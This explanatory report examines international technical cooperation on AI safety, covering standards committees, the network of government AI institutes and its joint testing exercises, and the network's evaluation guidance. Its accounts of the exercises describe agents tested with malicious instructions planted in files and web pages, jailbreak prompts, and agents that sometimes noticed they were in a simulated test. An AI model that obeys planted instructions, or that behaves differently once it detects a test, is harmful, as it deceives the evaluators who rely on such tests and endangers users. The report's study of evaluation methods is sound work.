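# Why technical AI safety cooperation between states stalls or delivers

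## Which international bodies do technical work on AI safety, and what counts as a usable result?

In technical cooperation on AI safety, governments and organisations that work with them test AI systems together, write technical standards for them and assess the evidence about their risks. Unlike treaties and summit declarations, this work produces test procedures, standards, measurements and reports. Most of it is recent. A worldwide committee for AI standards has existed since 2017, but the British and American governments announced their offices for testing advanced AI only in November 2023, the month of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England.

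Some of these efforts have produced results that regulators, AI companies or testers now use. Others have produced documents that came late or that nobody has visibly used. One explanation is a body's design, meaning its task, deadline, staff and rules on sharing information. Competing explanations are distrust between states, which may make them cooperate badly under any rules, and the difficulty of measuring AI systems. Choosing between these explanations requires knowing which bodies do this work and what success would mean for them.

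### Five kinds of body

The oldest kind of body is the worldwide standards committee. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) run a joint committee for information technology, JTC 1, whose subcommittee for AI is SC 42. JTC 1 decided to create SC 42 on 6 October 2017 and chose the American National Standards Institute to run it, according to IEC's *Establishment of a new subcommittee on Artificial intelligence* (2017). Governments take part only indirectly, because ISO's members are national standards bodies, one per country, some of them part of the state and others private associations, according to ISO's *Consumers and Standards*. An American chairs SC 42, and the heads of its working groups come from Canada, Ireland, Japan and China, among other countries (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024).

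SC 42's European counterpart is JTC 21, a joint committee of the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC. It adopts international standards where they fit and writes its own where EU law needs something else. For example, ISO and IEC already had a standard for managing AI inside an organisation, ISO/IEC 42001, but the European Commission says it asked for a new one because the existing standard's goals and definitions did not match the quality management system that the EU's AI Act requires. JTC 21's standards can also gain a legal force that SC 42's lack. Once the Commission cites one in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it has a presumption of conformity, which means the authorities must treat the company as meeting the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can prove otherwise.

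AI institutes are government offices that test advanced AI systems. Many began as "AI safety institutes". The British one is now the AI Security Institute, and the American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Nine countries and the European Union have belonged to a network of these institutes since November 2024. In December 2025 it took the name International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network) and Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. China, which heads a working group in SC 42, is not a member.

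Scientific panels summarise existing research for governments and do no testing of their own. For the International AI Safety Report, the British government commissioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio as chair and set up an advisory panel of nominees from 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich states. The panel advised on the second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), but the independent writers had full discretion over the text. The United Nations has since created its own 40-member panel.

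The smallest arrangement is an agreement between two institutes, such as the one Britain and the United States signed on 1 April 2024. The US Department of Commerce said the agreement's purpose was to develop tests for the most advanced models, and the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024) lists what the two sides planned to do.

| Example | Who set it up | When | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
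| SC 42 | ISO and IEC, through JTC 1 | 2017 | Write AI standards for worldwide use; guide other committees that work on AI applications |
| JTC 21 | CEN and CENELEC | June 2021 | Adopt or write European AI standards, including those that support the AI Act |
| The Network | Nine governments and the EU | November 2024 | Build shared, internationally recognised ways to measure advanced AI |
| International AI Safety Report | UK government, after the Bletchley summit | November 2023 | Summarise the evidence on capabilities and risks, without recommending policies |
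| UK–US agreement | The two governments | April 2024 | Develop a shared approach to testing; run at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model |

### What the work consists of

An evaluation is a systematic assessment of what an AI system can do, how it can fail or what effects it may have. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) notes that developers and regulators use evaluations to decide whether a system is safe to release, and that companies use them to find out whether it can take over a given job. Many evaluations rest on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The score depends on more than the model's ability. For instance, it will be too high if the questions were in the model's training data, a problem that Bengio and colleagues list as data contamination. The score also depends on the marker, which is often a second AI model called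 the judge model.

Elicitation, the effort a tester puts into prompts, tools and settings to bring out a model's best performance, causes even more trouble. If one team allows a model a single attempt at each task, while another allows ten attempts and lets the model run its own code, they may report very different scores for the same model on the same benchmark without either having made a mistake. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, therefore includes elicitation experiments in its advice on automated evaluations. But NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which invited comments until March 2026, described consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluation as "only beginning to emerge".

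ISO and IEC define a standard as a document, based on consensus and approved by a recognised body, that gives rules, guidelines or characteristics "for common and repeated use". It need not contain a test or even a requirement, and can consist of guidance or a procedure for running an organisation. It is voluntary unless a law makes it compulsory.

Consensus in this setting means general agreement, not necessarily unanimous, without sustained opposition on important points from any important part of the interests involved. At the international level, the committee's chair generally judges whether it exists, in consultation with the committee's secretary and the project leader. A determined minority can therefore hold up a text without having a formal veto, and much depends on how long the chair is willing to wait. A scientific panel can handle disagreement more easily. The UK government's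 *International AI Safety Report* (2024) summarises the report's own procedures, under which authors should seek agreement but can note dissenting views in the text. A standard could hardly do the same, because a manufacturer cannot use a clause saying that the experts could not agree how accurate the product has to be.

Each of these bodies has a secretariat, the paid staff who organise the work, draft documents and keep the timetable. Danish Standards, Denmark's national standards body, provides the secretariat for JTC 21.

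### A test for usable results

Bodies of such different kinds are hard to compare by counting what they publish. Four questions can be put to all of them:

1. Delivery: did the body produce the thing that its task names?
2. Punctuality: did it do so by the date first set?
3. Applicability: could a competent team that took no part in the work apply or repeat it from the written record alone?
4. Uptake: did a regulator, developer or tester outside the body use it, and does some document show that they did?

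An output is usable if it passes on delivery, applicability and uptake. Punctuality gets a separate mark because people may still use a late standard, although lateness can do real damage where companies have to comply with a law before the standard for it exists. Punctuality is judged against the original deadline, since otherwise a body could always be punctual by moving its deadline.

In an invented example, two institutes announce in January that they will publish a common method by September for testing whether AI models can find security flaws in software. They publish a thirty-page document on time. It advises testers to choose "representative" tasks, give the model "adequate" tools and check the results with "appropriate" care. An institute in a third country tries to follow it, but can't tell how many tasks to use, how many attempts to allow the model at each, or whether a flaw counts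 if the model finds it but cannot exploit it. Two teams could follow the document faithfully and report success rates of 20% and 60%, and nobody could tell whether the model or the method caused the difference. A year later, no regulator cites the document, no developer mentions it when releasing a model, and no outside tester has adopted it. The project met its goal of publishing a method by September, but the method fails on applicability and uptake.

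These bodies can fix the first of these failures by publishing a list of the tasks, the number of attempts, the tools, the scoring rule, the exact instructions to any judge model, and preferably the raw records of the runs. That detail doesn't guarantee that anyone will use the result. A precise protocol can go unused because no regulator has asked the question it addresses, and officials may cite a vague document instead because it commits nobody to anything.

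The four questions do not fit every body equally well. A scientific report contains no procedure to repeat, so it counts as applicable in a weaker sense, if a reader can trace a claim to its evidence and rely on it in a decision. CEN and CENELEC deliver a European standard by publishing it, but its legal effect depends on the European Commission, which reviews the text before citing it in the Official Journal. Uptake is the hardest of the four to observe. It is strong evidence of uptake if a regulator requires a test or a developer runs it, but a favorable mention in a speech is almost no evidence. Government testers also keep part of their work confidential, so a result may have been used even if there is no public record of it.

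### Four features of design

The features that might explain success or failure are the mandate, the deadline, the staffing and the rules on sharing information.

A body's mandate is its written task together with the authority that gave it. Mandates vary widely in precision. The UN panel's is fairly exact, calling for one summary report a year that is relevant to policy but not prescriptive, and short thematic briefs where the panel sees a need. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) also confines the panel to non-military AI. SC 42's mandate is to serve as the focus of JTC 1's standards programme on AI, which leaves the committee to decide what to write.

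A deadline for the output creates more pressure when an event depends on it. The General Assembly, for example, had the UN panel present its annual report at a yearly meeting of governments. The published summary of the UK–US agreement gives no date for the joint test, so it can't be used to judge whether the test was on time. Some deadlines are unrealistic. In March 2022, CEN-CENELEC's *Business Plan for JTC 21* (2022) noted that the draft AI Act implied having standards ready by the end of 2024, less than three years away, and that a European standard takes about three to five years to develop.

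Staffing here means the secretariat, the people who do the technical work, and the money that pays for both. Bengio and colleagues list fourteen people in their report's secretariat, nine at the British institute and five at Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. The UN General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to arrange support for the UN panel "within existing resources" and invited voluntary contributions.

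Information-sharing rules determine who may see models, test results and drafts. Under the UK–US agreement, the institutes intended to share information across all their activities, but only as national laws, regulations and contracts allowed. An institute that examines an unreleased model usually does so on terms agreed with the developer, and those terms may bar it from sharing the results with its partner. The institutes promised a joint test only on a publicly accessible model, where this problem mostly doesn't arise.

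### Why a few cases cannot settle the causes

Even if bodies with precise mandates and full-time staff deliver more often, the mandates and staff may not be the reason. Scoring each of the four features as strong or weak gives 16 possible combinations, and scoring political agreement and task difficulty the same way raises the total to 64. The five bodies in the table can cover at most five of these, so nearly every comparison we would want to make lacks a case.

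The features also occur together. The UK–US agreement has two members, who are close allies, and a modest first task, while SC 42 has members from rival powers and covers all of AI. If the two institutes finish sooner, the reason may be their narrow task, their governments' trust in each other, or having only one partner to consult, and the outcome alone is not enough to tell which. Good design may also be partly a result of political agreement, because governments that already agree find it easy to write a precise mandate and pay for staff.

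Comparing a single body before and after a change gives better evidence, because its subject and most of its members stay the same. JTC 21 is a possible case. By September 2025, CEN, CENELEC and the committee's secretariat had shortened administrative steps and allocated more resources to speed up the work, according to the secretariat's slides in the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025). The effect of these changes is hard to isolate, because the Commission had also set a later deadline that year and the first drafts were approaching maturity anyway. Bodies also tend to reform when they are performing worst, so some recovery might have come without the reforms.

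The other useful comparison is between two bodies that work under the same law. The AI Act led to both JTC 21's standards and a Commission-endorsed code of practice for general-purpose AI models. The legislature was the same and the political climate was roughly the same, so a difference in speed is harder to attribute to either. The comparison is still imperfect, because the standards cover high-risk AI systems, the code covers general-purpose models, and only the standards can bring a presumption of conformity. That legal weight gives companies more reason to fight over the standards' wording, which could slow the drafting even with identical staff and deadlines. Participants' accounts may show which obstacle came first, but they need some discounting because a secretariat that has missed a deadline has a motive to mention the difficulty of the subject before its own shortcomings.

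## Do institutes in different countries get the same result from the same test?

Two institutes that run the same benchmark on the same model should get roughly the same score. If they don't, neither can rely on the other's tests, and the same product may pass in one country and fail in another. The Network held three joint testing exercises between October 2024 and July 2025, and two of its members, Singapore and South Korea, later ran each other's tests on their own. The institutes often got different scores, but they could usually trace the difference to how they had run or marked the test. The most recent pair of results agrees fairly well.

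### The pilot of 2024

In October and November 2024, teams from the United States, Britain and Singapore tested Llama-3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. They wanted findings to discuss at the Network's first meeting, in San Francisco on 20 November. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, published under the Network's old name, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, describes the work as a proof of concept. The teams chose three public benchmarks. GSM8K consists of word problems in school mathematics. SQuAD2.0 asks questions about short passages, and some have no answer in the passage, so it also tests whether a model makes things up. MMMLU covers fourteen languages, and only the American team ran it. The teams knew that GSM8K and SQuAD2.0 were probably too easy to tell good models apart, but used them because they were studying the process of testing together.

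All three teams tested the model on GSM8K by showing it eight solved problems before each new one and asking it to reason step by step, a technique called chain of thought. The American and Singaporean teams used the same eight problems, but Singapore got 89.9%, while the other two teams got around 95 or 96%. The teams then shared their code and output logs, read the transcripts together and found two causes. One was parsing, the step in which a program extracts the final answer from the model's text. If the answer is in a form the program can't read, a correct solution is marked wrong. The other was the limit on tokens, the word fragments in which a model writes. A low limit can cut off the reasoning before the answer appears. With both settings aligned, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%. GSM8K's test set has 1,319 problems, so if the team ran all of them, the set-up accounted for about 83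 of the original failures.

Scores on SQuAD2.0 varied more, this time because the institutes deliberately used different prompts. The British team gave the model basic instructions and no examples and got a score of 73.3. The Singaporean team gave basic instructions and four examples and got 77.5. The American team gave no examples but used chain of thought and detailed instructions, which it had spent extra time tuning for this benchmark, and got 82.7.

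These are F1 scores, which combine precision (P, the share of the model's answer that appears in the reference answer) with recall (R, the share of the reference answer that the model gave) by the formula 2PR/(P + R). If the reference is "Paris, France" and the model writes "Paris", precision is 1, recall is ½ and F1 is about 0.67. The score therefore depends heavily on wording, and an instruction about answer length can raise the score of a model that already understood the passage.

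### Were the gaps due to chance?

Any score on a limited set of questions depends partly on luck, and the British and American teams expressed this uncertainty as a ± figure. Readers can check whether luck could explain a gap between two scores by dividing the gap by the scores' combined uncertainty, √(s₁² + s₂²), where s₁ and s₂ are the two ± figures.

| Benchmark | Singapore | UK | US | UK–US gap | Combined uncertainty | Gap ÷ uncertainty |
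|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 96.2 (first 89.9) | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.78 | 2.0 |
| SQuAD2.0 | 77.5 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | 82.7 ± 0.3 | 9.4 | 0.50 | 18.8 |

The teams did not define the ±, so the calculation assumes it means one standard error, the typical distance between a score on a sample of questions and the score on an unlimited supply of similar ones. The reported numbers fit the standard error formula for right-or-wrong questions, √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share correct and n is the number of questions. The formula gives 0.61 and 0.51 points for GSM8K's 1,319 problems, and about 0.41 and 0.35 for the 11,873 questions in SQuAD2.0's public development set. If the teams meant a 95% interval, the true standard errors would be about half as large and both ratios would roughly double.

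A ratio of 2.0 is borderline. Chance alone would put two given teams that far apart about 4% of the time, and three teams make three pairs in which it could happen. Chance can't plausibly explain a ratio of 18.8. If anything, the formula overstates the gap that chance would produce, because it treats the two scores as independent. Both teams gave the same questions to the same model, so an unusually hard set would have lowered both scores.

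That leaves method as the explanation for the SQuAD2.0 gap, and the difference in method that the teams introduced and recorded was prompting. The data don't show which part of the prompting caused the gap, because the American team changed the reasoning and the instructions together and nobody tested either change alone. Singapore's 4.2-point lead over Britain is also too large to be chance if its uncertainty was similar, and the four examples are the obvious candidate for the cause.

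Error bars don't protect against mistakes like Singapore's. Its first GSM8K score, 89.9, would have had a standard error of about 0.8, so the gap from the American score would have looked highly significant, even though the marking and the token limit caused it. The team had reason to look for a fault because two other teams had scored much higher on a test that strong models nearly always pass. On a new test of dangerous capabilities, with no known answer to compare against, an institute working alone might well have published a similarly wrong score.

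If a law had required a score of 80 on SQuAD2.0, Llama-3.1 would have passed in Washington and failed in London and Singapore. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes concluded that testers should settle and register their methods before they start, and report how a score varies with the amount of prompt tuning.

### Ten languages

The American team found that Llama did much worse on MMMLU in Yoruba and Swahili than in English. But the team gave the model worked examples in English throughout, which may have exaggerated the gap. The Network's next exercise focused on language and tested safety instead of school mathematics. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) came out on 10 February 2025, as the AI Action Summit opened in Paris, and the full evaluation report followed in June.

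*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institutes translated over 6,000 prompts and tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B), in ten languages. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its rules. A response was acceptable if it was relevant and did not help anyone do harm. A judge model and then human annotators marked every response, and the human verdict took precedence.

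On average, 85.1% of one model's responses were acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Most languages scored slightly lower than English, though all were within about 10 to 15% of it. Results were weakest on jailbreaking, where at least one of the models gave an acceptable response only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. On privacy, though, English scored about 8 points below the best other language for one model and about 14 points below it for the other.

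The judge model's labels differed from the human annotators' on 18.9% of responses in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin, and on more than 5% in six of the ten languages. Usually the judge model had accepted a response that opened with a warning but then gave harmful help. In one case, a user asked about running a DNA test on a lock of hair from a named man at a given address. The model explained what such a test needs and recommended legal advice. The judge model accepted this because of the warning, while the annotator rejected it because the detail seemed to encourage the test. Part of the difficulty is that the human label is also a judgement call, and reasonable people could agree with the judge model's label here.

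Translation also caused problems. Canada's annotators found that a prompt meant to get the model to breach copyright on T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* didn't test this in Canada, because the copyright had already expired there. Most results also rest on a single run and very few annotators per language. The exercise compares languages far more than institutes, because Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages while most of the other institutes translated and annotated. Only Australia and Japan reran the models, in Mandarin and Japanese, to check whether the computing environment affected the results.

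### Agents: fraud and data leakage

By July 2025, when the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources published *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), the Network had moved on to agents, systems in which a model plans a task and carries it out with software tools. Agents are harder to test because the marker has to assess a whole record of actions. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report two separate strands of testing in *International Joint Testing Exercise*.

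The first strand covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with 156 tasks in each of nine languages. In 93, the user asked for something harmful, and the agent passed by refusing outright. In 38, the request was harmless, but a file or web page the agent had to read contained a planted malicious instruction. In the remaining 25, the request was innocent but vague or risky, such as posting a list of messages, one of which contained a password. Refusing a harmless request counted as a failure.

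The larger, closed model passed between about 33% and 57% of tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller open-weight model passed between about 14% and 35%. Seah and colleagues think agents may be less safe than chatbots, because the best categories in the previous exercise reached about 99%. They warn, however, that the two exercises used different models and topics.

The pass rate reflects both caution and competence. In Farsi, both agents often began harmful tasks but only partly finished them, whereas in English they completed them. Canada's team concluded that the models were less able to use the translated tools, and expected the models to become less safe in Farsi as they improved. French annotators found a single pass rate across all three kinds of task extremely difficult to interpret.

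Two judge models also marked the records. According to *International joint testing exercise*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), one disagreed with human annotators in 15 to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23 to 41%, with averages of about 23% and 28%. The judges were lenient in most languages, in some cases passing an agent that had started on a malicious request and then paused to ask a question. But subtracting a fixed amount for leniency would not have corrected the scores, because a judge was sometimes stricter than the annotators. On 25 English tasks with planted instructions, Japanese annotators passed the larger model 84% of the time and a judge model passed it 28% of the time. On the 25 innocent tasks, the annotators passed the smaller model 28% of the time and the judge passed it 72% of the time.

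Humans did not fully agree with one another either. Singapore ran the English tests, and the pass rates reported for the larger model were close enough for most purposes, at 57.1% from Canada, 59.5% from Korea and 60% from France. On the 25 innocent tasks, however, Japan reported a pass rate of 28% for the smaller model and Australia reported 12%, or seven passes against three. Because the model's behaviour was already recorded, the difference must come from the marking or from the treatment of unclear cases. This suggests that aligned software would remove only some of the disagreement between institutes.

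### Agents: cybersecurity

For the second strand, Britain, the EU AI Office and Australia tested two open-weight models, labelled E and F, on hacking puzzles in which the agent has to find a hidden string of text. They used 40 professional-level puzzles from the Cybench benchmark and 79 easier ones from Intercode. They agreed on a baseline of ten attempts per puzzle and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, then changed one setting at a time. Seah and colleagues then estimated the effect of each change with a statistical model that accounts for each puzzle's difficulty.

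The choice of benchmark mattered most. In one set of runs, Model E solved 67.5% of Intercode tasks but 10.5% of Cybench tasks. It ran out of tokens on about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts, but doubling the token limit to 5 million brought almost no extra successes because the model was mostly repeating itself. The uncertainty of the scores fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off.

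Changing the prompts and removing single tools had no significant effect. This seems to contradict the pilot, but it is limited evidence that prompts and tools don't matter. Model F's score on Intercode fell from 56.5% to 50.8% under one of the new prompts, a drop that would matter in practice, but the uncertainty was too wide to confirm it. When the testers removed the tool for running Python, the agents ran it another way because it was still installed. The prompts also changed less than in the pilot, and puzzles of this kind have one exact answer, so a better-phrased response doesn't raise the score.

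Temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next word, affected only one of the two models, and the published accounts conflict over which. The detailed results of Seah and colleagues show the effect in Model E. As the temperature rose from 0.55 to 1.15, that model tried about 142% more distinct actions on Intercode and its average score fell by about 39%. Their key findings and UK AISI's summary attribute the effect to Model F. The figures support Model E, so the labels were most likely swapped in the summary. The general advice to tune settings separately for each model still holds, but anyone who used the summary to choose a temperature for Model F would be misled.

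Broken test environments also caused false failures. One Intercode prompt named a file "encrypt.txt" when the file was actually "encrypt.py", and four of ten attempts failed as a result. A keyword search found signs of faults in the environment in 13% of Model E's failed attempts and 40% of Model F's. The strand shows which settings can change a score, but not whether the three institutes would have reached the same score independently, because the published results are broken down by model and not by institute.

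### Did the lessons carry over?

After the second exercise, the institutes used two judge models instead of one and kept the judges' verdicts off the annotators' main sheet so they would not influence the human marks. They also recorded hallucinations and inconsistent behaviour separately from safety. Vij and colleagues had recommended several runs in every language, but the fraud and leakage strand again relied on one. The cybersecurity strand did better, with ten attempts per puzzle.

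The Network does not appear to have held a fourth exercise in 2026. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), an account of the July members' meeting in Seoul, covers the Network's first guidance document and essays by individual institutes, but no new joint test. Singapore and Korea continued the work on a smaller scale, returning to the pilot's question and each running the same scenarios on separately built systems.

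The two institutes applied several lessons from the agent exercise. Data in that exercise included addresses like bob@example.com, and agents sometimes noticed that they were in a simulation, so the new tests used realistic names and web domains. The judge model now answered narrow yes-or-no questions, such as whether an email disclosed an API key (a password for software), instead of giving one overall verdict. It marked a safety question as not applicable if the agent never reached the risky step.

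The institutes in Singapore and Korea got very different results at first. In Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026), published in January, the best model handled the task both correctly and safely in 39.4% of Singapore's runs and 8.2% of Korea's. The institutes attributed the gap to differences in set-up and in the software around the model. They refined the tests and ran a new round with twelve scenarios, six designed by each side. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026), published in June, reports this second round. Both institutes used the same three agent models, the same judge model and ten runs per scenario, but they used different testing software, different limits on run length and different ways for the agent to talk to a simulated user.

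The table gives the share of runs that were fully correct and fully safe. Singapore excluded 17 runs that hit its step limit, all on Korea's scenarios, whereas Korea excluded none. The last column counts those 17 as failures, which makes the comparison fairer.

| Scenarios | Model | Korea's runs | Singapore's runs, as published | Singapore's runs, unfinished ones counted as failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
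| Singapore's six | A | 15.0% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| Singapore's six | B | 35.0% | 58.3% | 58.3% |
| Singapore's six | C | 26.7% | 23.3% | 23.3% |
| Korea's six | A | 20.0% | 21.4% | 20.0% |
| Korea's six | B | 31.7% | 36.4% | 33.3% |
| Korea's six | C | 18.3% | 19.2% | 16.7% |

Baek and colleagues take the remaining variation as a sign of how hard it is to reproduce results on independently built systems, but the table allows a more favorable reading. With unfinished runs counted, the two results in five of the six pairs are within about three and a half points of each other, which is well within chance for 60 runs a side. The exception is Model B on Singapore's scenarios, where the institutes differ by 23 points, about 2.6 times the combined standard error, on how often the model did the job properly. Even there they agree about safety, since the model met every safety criterion in 100% of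 Singapore's runs and 98.3% of Korea's.

Institutes whose totals agree can still differ in other ways. On Korea's scenarios, Singapore found that Model B met more of the correctness criteria than Model A, and Korea found the opposite. The improvement since January cannot be credited to better alignment alone, because the institutes also changed some of the models and scenarios.

The narrower questions seem to have helped the judge model. Human annotators checked a tenth of the runs and agreed with the judge on 99.3% of criteria in Singapore's runs and 95.6% in Korea's. Criteria are easier to agree on than whole tasks, so these figures are not directly comparable with the 23 to 28% disagreement in the agent exercise. But Singapore also measured agreement on whole runs and got 91.7%, or 8.3% disagreement, which is still a large improvement. The judge and the tasks were different too, so the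 narrower questions may not account for all of it.

### Are the results usable?

All three exercises delivered what they had promised, and the pilot was ready for its meeting in San Francisco. The pilot teams named the settings that had caused trouble but did not publish the prompts or token limits, so an outsider can learn from their experience but can't repeat the test. The data from the second exercise are in a public repository, and the cybersecurity teams published their main settings. But the teams in the later exercises did not disclose which model earned which score. An outside team can rerun the method on its own model, but can't check whether it gets the published score.

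Uptake is the weakest point. Singapore and Korea clearly used the lessons, but both had taken part in the exercises. The institutes' accounts mention no regulator who relied on a score and no developer who changed a model because of one. This is unsurprising, since the institutes tested models already on the market and said from the start that they were interested in method rather than results.

There is a good case for starting with public benchmarks and released models. The teams could exchange code, transcripts and raw results without asking a developer's permission, which is how they found the GSM8K errors. Parsing faults and tight token limits can spoil a test of dangerous capabilities as easily as a test of school mathematics, so it is better to find them first in a test whose result won't affect any decision. If the three teams had started with an unreleased model and a secret test,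 a gap of six points could have started an argument about the institutes' competence or about the model itself.

The objection is that this kind of practice can go on indefinitely without informing a decision. Nobody had to decide whether to release Llama-3.1, and no purchaser can act on the finding that "Model B" leaked almost nothing in Singapore's scenarios without knowing which model it is. Tests that inform real decisions also involve difficulties the exercises avoided, such as confidential models, little time, and developers who dispute the result. Skill at comparing GSM8K scores may not help institutes handle them.

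The defence is strong for the November 2024 exercise, when three new offices had never tested anything together. It is weaker for the agent exercise, whose organisers still put method first, and weaker still now that more than a year has passed without another exercise across the whole Network. UK AISI reports that France's institute has since advised evaluators with limited resources to settle first which decision a test will inform, for whom, and what result would change the next step. A joint exercise that followed this advice would need a named model, a threshold agreed beforehand, and a rule for what to do if two institutes' results fall on opposite sides of that threshold.

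## What has the network of AI institutes agreed on, and who uses it?

The joint exercises gave the Network a list of ways a test can go wrong, from a tight token limit to a lenient judge model. Testers outside the institutes benefit only if someone turns that list into written advice. The Network published its first guidance in July 2026, about 20 months after its founding. Testers can follow much of its advice on keeping records, but it doesn't help them decide what a score means. There is little sign that anyone outside the member institutes and their governments has adopted the guidance.

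### From San Francisco to Seoul

The Network grew out of the Seoul Statement of Intent of 21 May 2024, in which governments at the AI Seoul Summit promised to cooperate on the science of AI safety. In September 2024 the American government announced that Kenya would be the last of the initial members, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), by the Washington think tank CSIS. This left Italy and Germany represented only through the EU, although both had signed the statement.

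The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024, with the United States as chair. Its mission statement (2024) described the members as technical organisations that aim to advance AI safety. They chose four priorities: safety research, best practices for testing, common approaches to matters such as interpreting test results, and the inclusion of countries at all stages of development. According to NIST's fact sheet on the launch (2024), they also agreed that assessments of the risks of advanced AI should be actionable, transparent, comprehensive, multistakeholder, iterative and reproducible. They postponed discussion of how to turn these criteria into a method.

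By the time the members met in Vancouver in July 2025, Britain and the United States had both dropped "safety" from their institutes' names. The head of South Korea's institute told the news service MLex that the members had discussed renaming the Network too, but that some opposed it and the proposal failed (Yoo, 2025, *AI safety institutes remain focused despite politics, South Korean official says*). The members adopted the new name in San Diego that December, and Britain became coordinator.

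UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* (2026) followed in February. It listed eight points on which the members agreed and five questions on which they did not, with a promise of more detailed guidance later in the year. That guidance came out in July, the same month the members met again in Seoul alongside a large machine-learning conference.

### What a tester can follow

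*Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is a 20-page document for third-party evaluators, the outside organisations that test models for businesses and governments. It covers automated evaluations, in which a program or a judge model marks the answers, and assumes the tester is using an existing benchmark. The table pairs each of February's eight points with the most specific instruction on that point in the July guidance.

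| Agreed in February | Most specific instruction in July | What July leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Set clear objectives | Define precisely what the test measures and what it excludes | Who checks the definition |
| Be transparent and reproducible | Keep full logs, with the model version, provider, code version and all settings | Whether anyone else may see the logs |
| Fit the settings to the purpose | Use separate questions for exploring, tuning and final scoring | The exact proportions |
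| Build in quality checks | Read transcripts; compare the judge model with human markers on a sample | The size of the sample and the agreement required |
| Report each evaluation separately | None | Everything |
| Make headline findings easy to understand | None | Everything |
| Strengthen validity | Report standard errors or similar; run several trials per question | How many trials, and how realistic the conditions must be |
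| Consider languages and cultures | None | Everything |

The rule on logs is the easiest to check, because the records either exist or don't. Such records would have revealed the faults behind Singapore's first mathematics score in the pilot. But under the guidance, testers should keep their logs and don't have to publish them or show them to a reviewer.

A tester who keeps adjusting prompts until the score rises may only have found prompts that suit that benchmark's questions. The guidance therefore recommends splitting the benchmark, with two to five questions for exploring, about 70 to 80% of the rest for tuning, and the other 20 to 30% kept unseen for the final score. A footnote calls the percentages a rule of thumb.

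They leave few questions for the final score when a benchmark is small. Of the 1,319 problems in GSM8K, 264 to 396 would remain. If a model gets 95% right, the standard error would rise from 0.6 percentage points on the full set to a tolerable 1.3 on 264 problems (√(0.95 × 0.05/264)). A benchmark of 40 difficult questions written by experts would keep only 8 to 12, so one lucky answer would raise the score by 8 points or more.

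Testers also have to make their own split if the benchmark doesn't come with one, so two institutes could follow the advice and still report scores on different questions. If each used 264 GSM8K problems, the choice of questions alone would give the gap between their scores a standard error of up to about 1.9 points. That is more than the 1.6 points that separated the British and American teams in the pilot. The Network could remove this source of disagreement by fixing one split for each common benchmark.

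Other recommendations are much looser. Testers should validate a judge model against human markers, but the guidance sets no minimum level of agreement, so a tester could find as much disagreement as there was in the agent exercise and still follow the guidance while using the judge. The difficulty of a benchmark should be "appropriate", and test conditions should resemble real use as far as is practical. The pilot teams had advised registering methods in advance. The glossary describes this as best practice, but the recommendations don't include it.

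The document therefore partly meets the standard of applicability. Two testers who follow it can still get different scores for the same model, but if both have kept the records, a third tester can use them to find out why.

### How much comes from the American draft

Much of the guidance is based on NIST AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmark evaluations that NIST released on 30 January 2026, two weeks before the Network listed its points of consensus. The draft has three parts, on choosing objectives and benchmarks, on running the evaluation, and on analysing and reporting the results. The Network's guidance covers the same topics as the first two parts, in the same order, but has no counterpart to the third. Advice on separate reports and readable headlines would belong in that third part, so testers who want it have to consult the NIST draft. Six passages in the guidance also refer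 readers to the draft for more detail on points the guidance does cover.

The main addition is fuller advice on elicitation, including the three-way split, which comes from a protocol by the British institute. The guidance also has a narrower audience, since NIST wrote for developers and companies that deploy AI as well as outside testers.

NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) presents February's consensus as reflecting many of the American institute's own efforts, including the draft. The agency has an obvious motive to describe an international agreement this way, but the text of the July guidance supports the description. The Network largely endorsed an American document and added a British method to it. This has some value, since a tester in Nairobi or Tokyo now has a government's assurance that the approach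 is sound, and ten members starting from scratch would probably have taken longer.

It also ties the guidance to a text that may change. NIST took comments until 31 March 2026, but the Network was already drafting by then, as most of the online sources in its bibliography are marked as accessed on 27 March. By early December, NIST had not listed a final version among its announcements. If the final version differs, the Network will have to revise its guidance or leave testers with references to an outdated draft.

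### Answers from single institutes

The five questions left open in February were whether an evaluation should start from a risk model (a theory of how the ability being measured could lead to harm), what to do first when money and time are short, what to keep secret, how flexible report templates should be, and how to test a whole AI system (the product built around a model, with its filters, tools and data).

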